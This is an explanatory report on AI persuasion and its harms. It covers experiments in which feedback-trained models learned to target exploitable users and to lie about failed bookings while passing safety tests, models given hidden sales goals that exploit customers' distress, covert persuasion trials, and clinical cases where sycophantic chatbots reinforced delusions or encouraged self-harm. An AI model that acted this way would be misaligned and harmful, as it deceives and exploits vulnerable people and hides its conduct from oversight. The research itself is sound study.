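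The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. It held thousands of conversations with simulated users, and another language model predicted how each user would rate the reply. The researchers then used these ratings to train the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which pushed it toward replies like the highly rated ones and away from replies like the poorly rated ones. They repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

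The experiment used four kinds of conversation: therapy, booking help, advice on risky choices and political questions. At first, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded bad behavior. Within a few training cycles, the model was encouraging therapy users to go ahead when they said they wanted to use drugs, steal or commit violence. When its booking tool failed, the model told the customer that the booking had gone through, since admitting the error earned a thumbs-down.

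Real therapy users would not all reward a chatbot for encouraging harmful behavior, so the researchers divided the simulated users into two groups. One group's background descriptions implied that the user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot therapist, and these users approved of the encouragement. The other group's descriptions implied an independent person who made their own decisions, and these users did not approve. Even when the first group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

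The descriptions of users contained clues about who was exploitable, so the model could earn approval from both groups by treating them differently. If it could not tell the groups apart, the other 98% would have corrected it, because encouraging everyone would please two users in a hundred and annoy the rest. The result held when the descriptions did not directly call the exploitable users gullible, and the effect showed little sign of weakening as the exploitable group became smaller.

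Standard safety tests missed the problem. Models trained with 2% exploitable users scored about the same as the original model on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, probably because the test questions did not contain the clues that set off the harmful behavior. Even with those clues, a test of average behavior would have trouble detecting a model that gives terrible advice to 2% of users and good advice to the rest.

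The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples to the training data, even when they made up 75% of it, did little to stop the harmful therapy advice, though it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking chats, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk customers out of traveling. Similar harmful behavior appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the Llama model.

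All the users in these experiments were simulated. They revealed their weaknesses in a written description and rated replies consistently, while a real person in crisis might do neither. The study also defined exploitable users by how they rated replies, not by how easily someone could change their minds. The therapy users already wanted to do the harmful thing, and the model learned to agree with them, which takes very little persuasive skill. Training changed the model's propensity to encourage harm in certain people, so the result is evidence about targeting but little evidence about capability.

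Some later and parallel studies have involved real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human approval led models to mislead their raters on factual and coding questions. Those models had no information about individual raters, so they could not single out the gullible ones. In a 2026 experiment by Sabour and colleagues, GPT-4o advised some participants while pursuing a hidden objective. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the adviser as helpful. These results suggest that models can learn to mislead real people, and that people can approve of an adviser that steers them toward worse choices, but neither study tested whether a model would learn to pick out the susceptible ones.

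### Assistants with a hidden business goal

Many companies give their website chatbots instructions that customers never see. Jiang and colleagues tested whether an instruction to sell something makes models exploit customers' weaknesses. They collected 619,600 replies from 15 models across 540 everyday decisions in areas such as travel, health, insurance and housing.

In one example, an airline customer says that money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a business goal, the model recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and used the customer's lack of money as a reason, beginning its advice with "Considering how tight things are right now".

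The researchers first recorded which option each model preferred when it had no goal, and kept only the cases with a clear preference. They then told the model to get the customer to choose the other option. Each customer message came in two matched versions that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." Two other AI models judged whether each reply used that sentence to push the customer toward the company's choice.

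A reply can use either version this way, since a salesman can also tell a rich customer that money is no obstacle. The researchers therefore measured how much more the goal increased exploitation in the vulnerable version than in the other. For example, if the goal raised exploitation from 1% to 16% of replies when money was tight, and from 1% to 6% when it was not, the effect would be 15 minus 5, or 10 percentage points. The table shows the actual results for the nine models with publicly available weights.

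| What the customer disclosed | Extra exploitation under the business goal (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Financial strain | +10.4 |
| Emotional distress | +6.7 |
| Having no one to ask | No effect |
| Low knowledge of the subject | –3.4 |

The researchers instructed the models to get the customer to choose a particular option and did not mention weaknesses. The models were still more likely to exploit distress or money trouble when a customer disclosed it. Their most common tactic with distressed customers was to promise emotional relief, while they usually told customers short of money that the purchase was a saving or an investment. When the researchers offered the models points for success and told them to think about the customer's wishes and fears, the effects rose to 15.8 points for financial strain and 11.6 for distress.

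The results for the other two weaknesses differ from what the fraud research would suggest, since having nobody to consult was a risk factor for some scams. But Jiang and colleagues measured what the models wrote, not what customers did. A person with no one to ask might be more likely to follow bad advice even if the model never mentions their isolation. The negative figure for low knowledge means that the goal led models to use a customer's claim to understand the subject more often than an admission of ignorance.

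Compliance varied widely between models. Under the plain instruction, the Gemini models promoted the company's choice in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies, GPT-4.1-mini in 66.9%, and GPT-5.4-mini in 31.3%. GPT-5.4-mini also exploited financial strain less than financial comfort, and it advised one customer who was short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell. GPT-6.1-sol, the most recent OpenAI model in the study, complied in no more than 2.1% of replies under any instruction.

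OpenAI's models improved from one generation to the next, but the newest Gemini model in the study had effects of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for financial strain, at least twice those of the open models. So greater general ability does not reliably make targeting better or worse. A developer's training choices probably matter more, and a customer's risk may depend on which model the airline bought.

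Jiang and colleagues wrote the customers' messages themselves, and each conversation consisted of one message and one reply. Judging exploitation is also somewhat subjective, and the two AI judges agreed only moderately well. When they did agree, their verdicts usually matched those of human reviewers. The study is good evidence that models given fairly ordinary sales instructions will target weaknesses that customers disclose, but it doesn't measure how often businesses give such instructions or how much harm results.

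The researchers also trained software to detect exploitation from the customer's message and the reply, without seeing the company's instructions. It distinguished exploitative sales pitches from others with about 83% accuracy, but it missed more exploitative pitches when the customer had disclosed a weakness than when they had said the opposite. A reply that exploits someone's distress and one that comforts them use many of the same words. Harm to vulnerable customers may therefore be harder to detect than harm to other customers.

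### Telling targeting from persuasive power

If most of an AI system's victims are ill, lonely or poor, one explanation is that these people are much easier to persuade. Another is that the system, or whoever controls it, puts more effort into influencing them. The threshold model can show how easily this extra effort could be mistaken for greater susceptibility.

In the earlier example based on the staged phone scam, vulnerable users' average threshold was 0.8 standard deviations below other users'. A chatbot that tried to influence everyone produced about 38 cases per million users, 18% of them among vulnerable users. If it instead tried to influence every vulnerable user but only one in ten of the others, it would produce about 10 cases per million, 69% of them among vulnerable users. A researcher who assumed that both groups were equally exposed would infer a gap of 1.5 standard deviations,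 almost twice the real one.

Harm concentrated among susceptible people is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive a system is. The harm can grow because a company starts training on thumbs-up ratings, or shrink because a newer model refuses to exploit customers. It can also spread to less susceptible people because conversations have become cheaper. Persuaders with other aims, such as a foreign government that wants to influence a minister, may avoid susceptible people altogether.

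Researchers can largely remove the effect of targeting by having the same system try to persuade everyone in a varied group. Differences in who changes their mind then reflect the people and the message rather than the persuader's choice of whom to pursue.

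## In experiments, does AI persuade some people much more than others?

In a randomized experiment, some participants talk with a chatbot that tries to change their minds, while others have a neutral chat or read something instead. Chance decides who is in each group, so the chatbot can't select people who are easy to persuade. If the groups differ afterward by more than chance would produce, the persuasion caused the difference. Experiments therefore measure persuasive capability more directly than counts of people who came to harm.

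### Average effects

In their 2025 study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues asked British adults to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Models instructed to persuade moved people 9.4 points toward the assigned side, compared with a control group. A conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model in one test, and 52% more persuasive in another.

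The 2026 contest between AI and human experts produced larger effects. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI moved people about 13 points, compared with about 5 for ordinary online volunteers, 7 for professional canvassers and 8 for elite debaters. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

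These numbers do not prove that AI became much more persuasive in a year, because the 2026 experiments on political attitudes always used the strategy that had worked best in 2025, supplying plenty of facts. That strategy had averaged 10.6 points in the earlier study, so newer models may account for some of the difference between that figure and the 2026 results.

The 2025 study also shows that developers have a scalable way to score persuasion. The researchers used 56,283 conversations, with people's ratings before and after, to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

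Ordinary updates can matter just as much. Two versions of GPT-4o, released less than eight months apart and probably the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. Training a model with ten times as much computing power adds an estimated 1.6 points or so. Persuasive capability may therefore jump when a company changes its training, which would leave less time between harm to the most susceptible people and harm to others.

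Akbulut and colleagues found that manipulative cues do not reliably predict success, and their policy conversations show this most clearly. In those conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a cue when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal, yet the two versions changed people's minds about equally often. In finance and health, the version instructed to manipulate did better on some measures.

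People were less likely to adopt the model's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned another group or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

### Are these effects really small?

A skeptic would say that changing people's minds is hard and that warnings about mass manipulation are usually stronger than the evidence supports. The tricks in popular books on influence have modest effects when psychologists test them. For example, persuading someone to grant a small favor first explains only about 2% or 3% of the variation in who later grants a bigger one. Experiments that pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot might also greatly overstate how much chatbots persuade people who use them for their own purposes.

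In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this last point directly. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly told the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted into a conversation. The rest used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks. Some of these people then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

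Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, those effects would correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. When the subject came up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

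In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 e-book readers chose a book from a large catalog in which a random fifth of the titles shown were secretly "sponsored."

| How people chose | Share who picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
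| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| The same, with instructions to hide its intent instead | 40.7% |

Random choice would give 20%, so the search page had almost no effect. The figure for the chatbot that hid its intent was nearly twice the search page's, although only 14.6% of its users reported noticing any bias. Covert persuasion can therefore work well when the user raises the subject. Someone who asks a chatbot every night whether the neighbors are spying on them also raises the subject, and would lack the protection that most of Velez and colleagues' participants had.

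The skeptic has stronger evidence that the effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. In a side test by Velez and colleagues, the effect of a chatbot defending social media shrank from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.03 over nine weeks.

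Repeated persuasion might prevent this fading, but the evidence is limited. In the basic income experiment, the third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the chatbot's argument heard it 1.87 times on average, compared with 0.78 times for the bottom third, but were no more persuaded. However, even the top third heard only about two passing remarks in eight weeks, which is very different from a nightly conversation.

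The stakes were also very low. Participants moved a slider, gave away pennies or chose an e-book. When Salvi and colleagues let people exchange their book for a dollar, between 61% and 70% did so in every shopping condition. It is much easier to steer someone toward a book they barely want than to persuade them to hand over their savings.

These results show that a conversation with AI can, on some subjects, change what many ordinary people think or choose that day. They don't show that AI can get a typical person to make a significant sacrifice or hold a new belief for long.

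### Differences between groups

If some kinds of people are much easier to persuade than others, their views should change more in the same experiment. Few of these studies report results by personal characteristics, and most that do find small or uncertain differences.

The most detailed results on education and trust come from a small study, *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 274 American participants talked with a chatbot that either asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money from them for no particular cause, or recommended a hotel. The table shows its results beside those of the larger studies.

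| Characteristic | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreeing with the model's side at the start | Moved 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
| Knowing little about the issue | AI beat human persuaders by 7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among better-informed people | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |
| Trusting the chatbot | Covert persuasion moved trusting people 0.060 standard deviations and others 0.021, which could be chance | Velez and colleagues |
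| Trusting AI in general | Each extra point on a seven-point scale raised the odds of being persuaded by 12%, which could be chance | Fan and colleagues |
| Education | Each step up raised the odds by 2%, which could be chance | Fan and colleagues |

The result for initial disagreement partly reflects the limits of the rating scale. On a 100-point scale, someone who rates a policy at 90 can move only 10 points toward it, while someone who rates it at 20 can move 80. In the basic income experiment, the chatbot argued against the policy with supporters and for it with opponents. The open conversation moved supporters by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22, perhaps because the case against the policy was more convincing.

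The findings on trust are too imprecise to show whether trusting people are easier to persuade. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the data are compatible with trusting people moving anywhere from slightly less than others to 0.13 standard deviations more, which would be almost four times the average covert effect. Fan and colleagues' data are compatible with anything from a 10% decrease to a 39% increase in the odds for each point of trust.

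In Fan and colleagues' study, what the chatbot asked for mattered much more than who it asked. The odds of paying were about 85% lower when the chatbot had no particular cause than when it was collecting for charity. Some participants also took a short tutorial in which they played an AI model in training. The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by an estimated 42%, though the result was only narrowly statistically significant. As with the warning letters to fraud victims, this suggests that susceptibility can be partly changed.

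The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested the widest range of characteristics, 14 in all, including demographic, political and psychological ones. Only initial attitude and knowledge of the issue clearly affected AI's lead over human persuaders. In 45 of the 49 groups the researchers examined, that lead was statistically significant and ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points.

That test measured AI's lead over human persuaders, not AI's full effect. If lonely people, for example, moved five points further than others whether the persuader was a human or an AI, AI's lead would be the same for both groups and the test would miss the difference.

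Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to back their view with a commitment, even though their beliefs were less likely to have grown stronger. But for these comparisons the researchers combined people who had talked with the AI and people who had only read cards, so the results don't show whether AI persuaded Indian participants more or less than the others.

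Matching the chatbot to the person seems to make little difference either. Personalization added just 0.43 points on average in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study. In Eder, Lechner and Jakesch's *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 1,000 people discussed a controversial topic with either an outgoing or a reserved chatbot. They rated a chatbot more trustworthy and persuasive when it shared their opinion, but matching their personality had little or no such effect.

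### Persuasion in parallel

The political scientist Alexander Coppock would predict small differences between groups. In 2020, Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported 59 randomized experiments on political advertisements. They concluded in their title that the effects "are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver." In his 2023 book, *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock argues more generally that political information moves different groups in the same direction by similar amounts. If Democrats and Republicans start 40 points apart and a message moves both 5 points in the same direction, they will still be 40 points apart.

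The AI experiments broadly fit this pattern, and their effects are much larger than those of advertisements. They give little evidence that AI persuades a recognizable group of susceptible people first, at least on policy questions. In the 2026 study, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

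In the threshold model, a success rate of 48% puts AI's strength almost exactly at the average opponent's threshold. So on questions like these, AI is already well past the stage of persuading only the most susceptible people. Some of these opponents were probably close to neutral, and a few might have switched without any persuasion, so AI's true strength relative to that threshold is somewhat lower.

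However, the main results of these experiments do not separate out the people who matter most to the claim, such as those who are lonely, recently bereaved or mentally ill. Akbulut and colleagues leave the exploitation of vulnerable people to future research. If a vulnerable group's average threshold were 0.8 standard deviations lower than other people's, as the staged telephone scam suggested for people with dementia, about 77% of the opponents in that group would have switched sides instead of 48%. Forty or fifty vulnerable participants would be enough to detect this difference, but only if the researchers knew which participants were vulnerable.

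The kind of persuasion matters too. AI's lead over human experts came from the amount of information it supplied, about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

Presenting many facts persuades only people who read them. It may work better on attentive volunteers than on people who are exhausted or confused, who might respond more to flattery or constant company. So a group that looks no more susceptible in these experiments could still be much more susceptible to other kinds of influence.

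### Why rare reactions disappear

An average effect of 9 points could mean that everyone moved 9 points, or that one person in ten moved 90 points while the rest didn't move. Researchers can't directly tell which happened, because they can't see how the same person would have answered without the conversation. Comparing groups helps only if the people who react strongly share a trait that the researchers measured.

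A very rare reaction has almost no effect on the average. If one person in 10,000 reacted so strongly that they moved the full 100 points, the average would rise by 0.01 points. The margin of error on AI's lead over elite debaters was about 1.5 points, 150 times as much. But for a chatbot with 500 million users, one in 10,000 would be 50,000 people.

Researchers could look for extreme individuals instead, but they would need a very large sample. If one person in 10,000 reacts this way, the chance that a study of n people includes at least one of them is

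1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

The covert group of the basic income experiment had 1,422 people, so the chance that it included at least one such person is about 13%. The 2026 contest between AI and human experts had 6,923 people, and the chance would be about 50% even if all of them had talked with a persuasive AI. The 2025 study had 76,977 participants and could have included as many as eight such people.

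A study can include highly susceptible people without being able to recognize them, because some participants will record an enormous change of opinion after misreading the question or dragging the slider the wrong way. Researchers therefore have to show that extreme changes are more common among people who talked with the AI than among those who did not.

| Goal, for a reaction that AI causes in 1 person in 10,000 | Participants needed |
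|---|---|
| A 95% chance of including at least one such person | About 30,000 |
| An 80% chance of a statistically significant difference, if extreme changes never happen without AI | About 79,000 in each of two groups |
| The same, if 5 people in 10,000 show an extreme change anyway | About 860,000 in each of two groups |

None of these experiments had nearly as many participants as the last figure. Even the second figure is about twice the number in the 2025 study, which was exceptionally large and divided its participants among many models and prompts.

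The people most likely to react strongly may also be missing from the samples. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues excluded people who failed a short writing test, and in 2026 they excluded people who failed an attention check. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million voters, and about one in 1,100 enrolled. People in the middle of a psychotic episode are unlikely to sign up for a study, pass its tests and answer a survey every week.

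Studies like these also measure the wrong outcome for detecting extreme reactions. A question about basic income would not reveal that a participant had come to believe the chatbot was sending them secret messages. The conversations in the 2026 contest lasted a median of 14 minutes, but a delusion might take weeks to develop. The absence of extreme reactions from the published results is therefore very weak evidence that they do not happen.

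A study of only vulnerable people would need far fewer participants. If all the extreme reactions occurred among the most vulnerable 1% of people, one in 100 of that group would react, and about 300 participants would give a 95% chance of including at least one. But the researchers would have to try to cause the harm they were studying, which no ethics committee is likely to allow. Experiments with simulated users avoid this problem, but they cannot show how often real people react this way. For now, most evidence about extreme reactions comes from people who have already had them.

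## Who has been harmed by chatbots so far?

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. People with psychosis may hear voices or have delusions, which are beliefs that don't change in the face of contrary evidence. Since 2025, doctors and journalists have described cases of AI psychosis among chatbot users. Persuasion experiments would almost certainly miss such rare and extreme reactions.

### One case in detail

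In *You're Not Crazy*, four psychiatrists in San Francisco (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describe one of the first cases in the medical literature, a patient whose chat logs they could read. Ms. A was a 26-year-old medical professional who took an antidepressant and a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She had never been psychotic or manic. She had worked with language models, though not with chatbots, and understood how they work.

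Ms. A began using GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, after losing 36 hours of sleep while on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wondered whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. During another sleepless night she gave ChatGPT more and more details about him and told it to use "magical realism energy." ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

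Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could talk to her brother. Doctors stopped the stimulant and gave her antipsychotic drugs, and after a week she went home free of delusions. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she went back to long conversations with ChatGPT. Three months later, after a flight left her short of sleep, the delusions returned. ChatGPT had switched to GPT-5 by then, and she found the new model "much harder to manipulate."

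Sleep loss, the stimulant, grief and what she called a longstanding tendency toward magical thinking could all have contributed. Pierre and colleagues still conclude from the logs that ChatGPT helped form the delusions in the first episode. The second episode weakens the case for blaming ChatGPT, because she relapsed largely without its encouragement.

### How common is it?

The largest clinical study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers looked for notes that mentioned AI, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the notes to discard accidental matches. Of the 73 patients who remained, 28 had used a chatbot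 in a way that made their psychosis worse. That is about one in 7,700 of the patients whose records were searched.

This is probably an underestimate, because a case counted only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. Bergson and colleagues consider their figure consistent with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. But OpenAI's estimate is five times as high and is based on signs in messages rather than diagnosed patients.

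A similar search in Denmark produced a higher rate, but it also counted suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and mania. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, or about one in 1,400. The number of notes of possible harm rose over time, which Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the research group, attributes partly to greater awareness among staff. He also thinks the records show only "the tip of the iceberg."

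Both studies cover only people in psychiatric care. In 2025 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to estimate the rate in the wider population by surveying readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten. *In Search Of AI Psychosis* reports 4,156 responses from readers who did not know the topic in advance. Alexander asked whether they, their family, their coworkers or any of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. About 1.7% said yes, and they reported 77 cases in all.

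If each reader had about 150 such people, the survey covered 623,400 people and found one case per 8,000. Chatbots had been popular for about a year, so Alexander rounded this to 1 in 10,000 people a year. To check the method, he also asked readers how many of these people had an identical twin or were named Michael. Their answers implied rates of 0.3% for twins and 1.2% for Michaels, close to the true rates of 0.4% and 1.3%.

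The check suggests the arithmetic is sound, but people can much more easily know that a friend is named Michael than that a friend has delusions. If readers would notice psychosis only in the 50 people they know best, the same 77 cases would imply a rate of about 1 in 2,700. Readers of a blog that often discusses AI may also have friends who differ from the general population.

Sixty of the descriptions were clear enough to classify and seemed to fit the label at least loosely. The table's last column divides the overall rate of 1 in 10,000 among them.

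| What the reader reported | Cases | Implied cases per million people per year |
|---|---|---|
| A psychotic illness before the chatbot | 19 | 32 |
| No earlier psychosis, but a major risk factor such as drug use, post-traumatic stress disorder or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 | 32 |
| No known risk factor, and odd beliefs without clear psychosis | 16 | 27 |
| No known risk factor, and full psychosis | 6 | 10 |

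The last row is Alexander's strict estimate, 1 in 100,000 people a year. It is based on only six cases, so given sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 260,000. Some of the six may also have had risk factors that their friends didn't know about. For example, a friend who didn't know about Ms. A's prescriptions or sleepless nights might well have put her in this row.

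### Whom does it affect?

The Vanderbilt researchers compared the 28 patients with patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and with patients who had used chatbots for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes.

| | Chatbot use worsened psychosis | Delusions about AI, no recorded chatbot use | Ordinary chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 28 | 17 |
| In a first psychotic episode | 61% | 29% | 18% |
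| Median age | 27.5 | 36.5 | 29 |
| Male | 68% | 50% | 88% |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 57% | 79% | 82% |

The difference in first episodes is the clearest result. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, offers an explanation in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Early psychosis is confusing, and people going through it are "hungry for answers," which a chatbot supplies at any hour. Someone who has lived with schizophrenia for 15 years may already have an explanation for the voices. Clinicians may also ask more questions when they first meet a patient, and so be more likely to hear about the chatbot.

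Patients with a first episode of psychosis had usually not been well beforehand. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases, become the subject of the delusion in six, and set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. One case fitted no category. The three previously healthy people make up 11% of the total, close to the 10% of Alexander's cases that involved full psychosis in someone with no known risk factor.

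Most of the patients also had a history of psychiatric treatment. Records showed psychiatric medication for 25 of the 28, including at least 14 of the 17 in a first episode, though the records may include drugs that doctors started during that episode. Such a history might therefore identify many of the people at risk, but it did not distinguish patients whom chatbots had harmed from psychotic patients who used them to look up recipes. The harmed patients had somewhat fewer earlier hospital stays, but this difference could be due to chance.

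### How a user and a chatbot can reinforce each other

*Folie à deux* ("madness of two") is a rare psychiatric condition in which one person adopts another's delusions. In the typical case that Astral Codex Ten describes, one person becomes psychotic through an ordinary illness, and a shut-in who lives with them and rarely talks to anyone else comes to share the delusions. Separating the two usually cures the second person.

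In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) propose that a chatbot and an isolated user can reinforce each other in a similar way. The user mentions an odd idea, a sycophantic model agrees, and the user restates the idea more confidently. Because a chatbot adapts to what is already in the conversation, its next reply is likely to go further too. Dohnány and colleagues call the result an "echo chamber of one" and trace the sycophancy to training on people's ratings of replies.

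Chatbot replies that each have only a small effect could add up to a delusion. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that they have made a historic discovery, and each flattering reply raises the odds by 5%. After 100 replies they would be 57% sure, and after 200 they would be more than 99% sure. If a skeptical friend halved the odds once every 14 replies, the belief would stay at about 1%. People don't revise their beliefs this mechanically, and many would begin to discount the flattery. Still, the example shows how two equally suggestible users might fare differently if one had a blunt friend and the other had nobody else to talk to.

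Psychiatrists in Britain and Germany argue that chatbots also build trust by copying a user's way of speaking and tailoring replies to their life, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, also include models' confident false statements among the contributing factors.

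The most detailed evidence comes from people who shared their chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had. An AI model labeled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' judgments about 78% of the time in a sample of 560.

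Chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. They told users that the users or their ideas had grand significance in 37.5% of messages, and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side.

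Mutual reinforcement would produce these patterns, but the study has no comparison group. Perhaps chatbots flatter millions of other people just as much without harming them. People may also have longer conversations and declare love more often because they are already deep in a delusion. The participants came largely from a support group and news stories, so they probably represent the most dramatic cases.

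In the logs, when users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56% of the time, and encouraged or assisted self-harm about 10% of the time. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

Psychosis can cause isolation as well as result from it. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who had already withdrawn from other people and believed that online media contained coded messages for him. He began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only later, during treatment. People who withdraw because they are becoming ill may turn to a chatbot for company, and the chatbot may then make the illness worse.

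### Does this count as persuasion?

A chatbot that only agrees with a user's settled delusion has not persuaded them, because they would have held the belief anyway. This may be true of the cases in the Vanderbilt study in which AI became the subject of a delusion.

In Ms. A's first episode, by contrast, she brought the idea to the chatbot as a question, and the replies helped turn it into a conviction. We would still call this persuasion, just as we would say a man was talked into a bad investment even if he was the first to mention it. The chatbot also gave warnings, but by her second night without sleep its encouragement seems to have mattered more to her.

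Chatbots sometimes supply the content of a user's beliefs too. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues describe "Allyson," a 29-year-old mother of two with no psychiatric history, who asked ChatGPT for advice about her marriage in March 2025. Later she asked whether it could reach other planes of reality, as a Ouija board supposedly does. ChatGPT claimed to have made contact, answering that "the guardians are responding right now," and she came to believe that one of these guardians was her true partner.

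A chatbot can also compete with a doctor for a patient's trust. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, report on a man in his 30s who became manic after using drugs. The drugs could explain the mania, but the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

Doctors' notes rarely contain the conversations, so it is hard to tell how often chatbots supply beliefs. The Vanderbilt researchers had a category for cases where the chatbot and the patient develop a harmful story together, but put none of the 28 patients in it. In the logs that Moore and colleagues read, chatbots often extended users' ideas and told them those ideas were important.

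Some of these cases involve persuasion, but they reflect a chatbot's tendency to agree with users more than its ability to persuade them, because a sycophantic chatbot pushes users in the direction they are already leaning.

### GPT-4o and its devoted users

Many of the known cases involve GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. On April 25, 2025, the company updated the model, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which had helped weaken the part of the training that limited sycophancy. Williams and colleagues had found a similar danger in experiments with simulated users in 2024.

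Growth in ChatGPT use could explain why most of the Vanderbilt cases came after GPT-4o's release. Of the 28 cases, 24 appear in records from after the release, and 81% of the chats in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied were with this model. Dohnány and colleagues put ChatGPT's users at 100 million two months after its launch and at 400 million a week in 2025. Suppose that an average of 100 million people a week used it before GPT-4o's release and 500 million did afterward. Since the Vanderbilt records also cover more months after the release than before it, about 87% of all use would fall after the release. We would then expect about 24 of the 28 cases to come after the release even if the new model made no difference.

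The April update lasted only days, so it can explain few of the cases by itself. Allyson's conversations began a month before it. In April, OpenAI also began letting ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations, which could strengthen a delusion by carrying it from one chat to the next.

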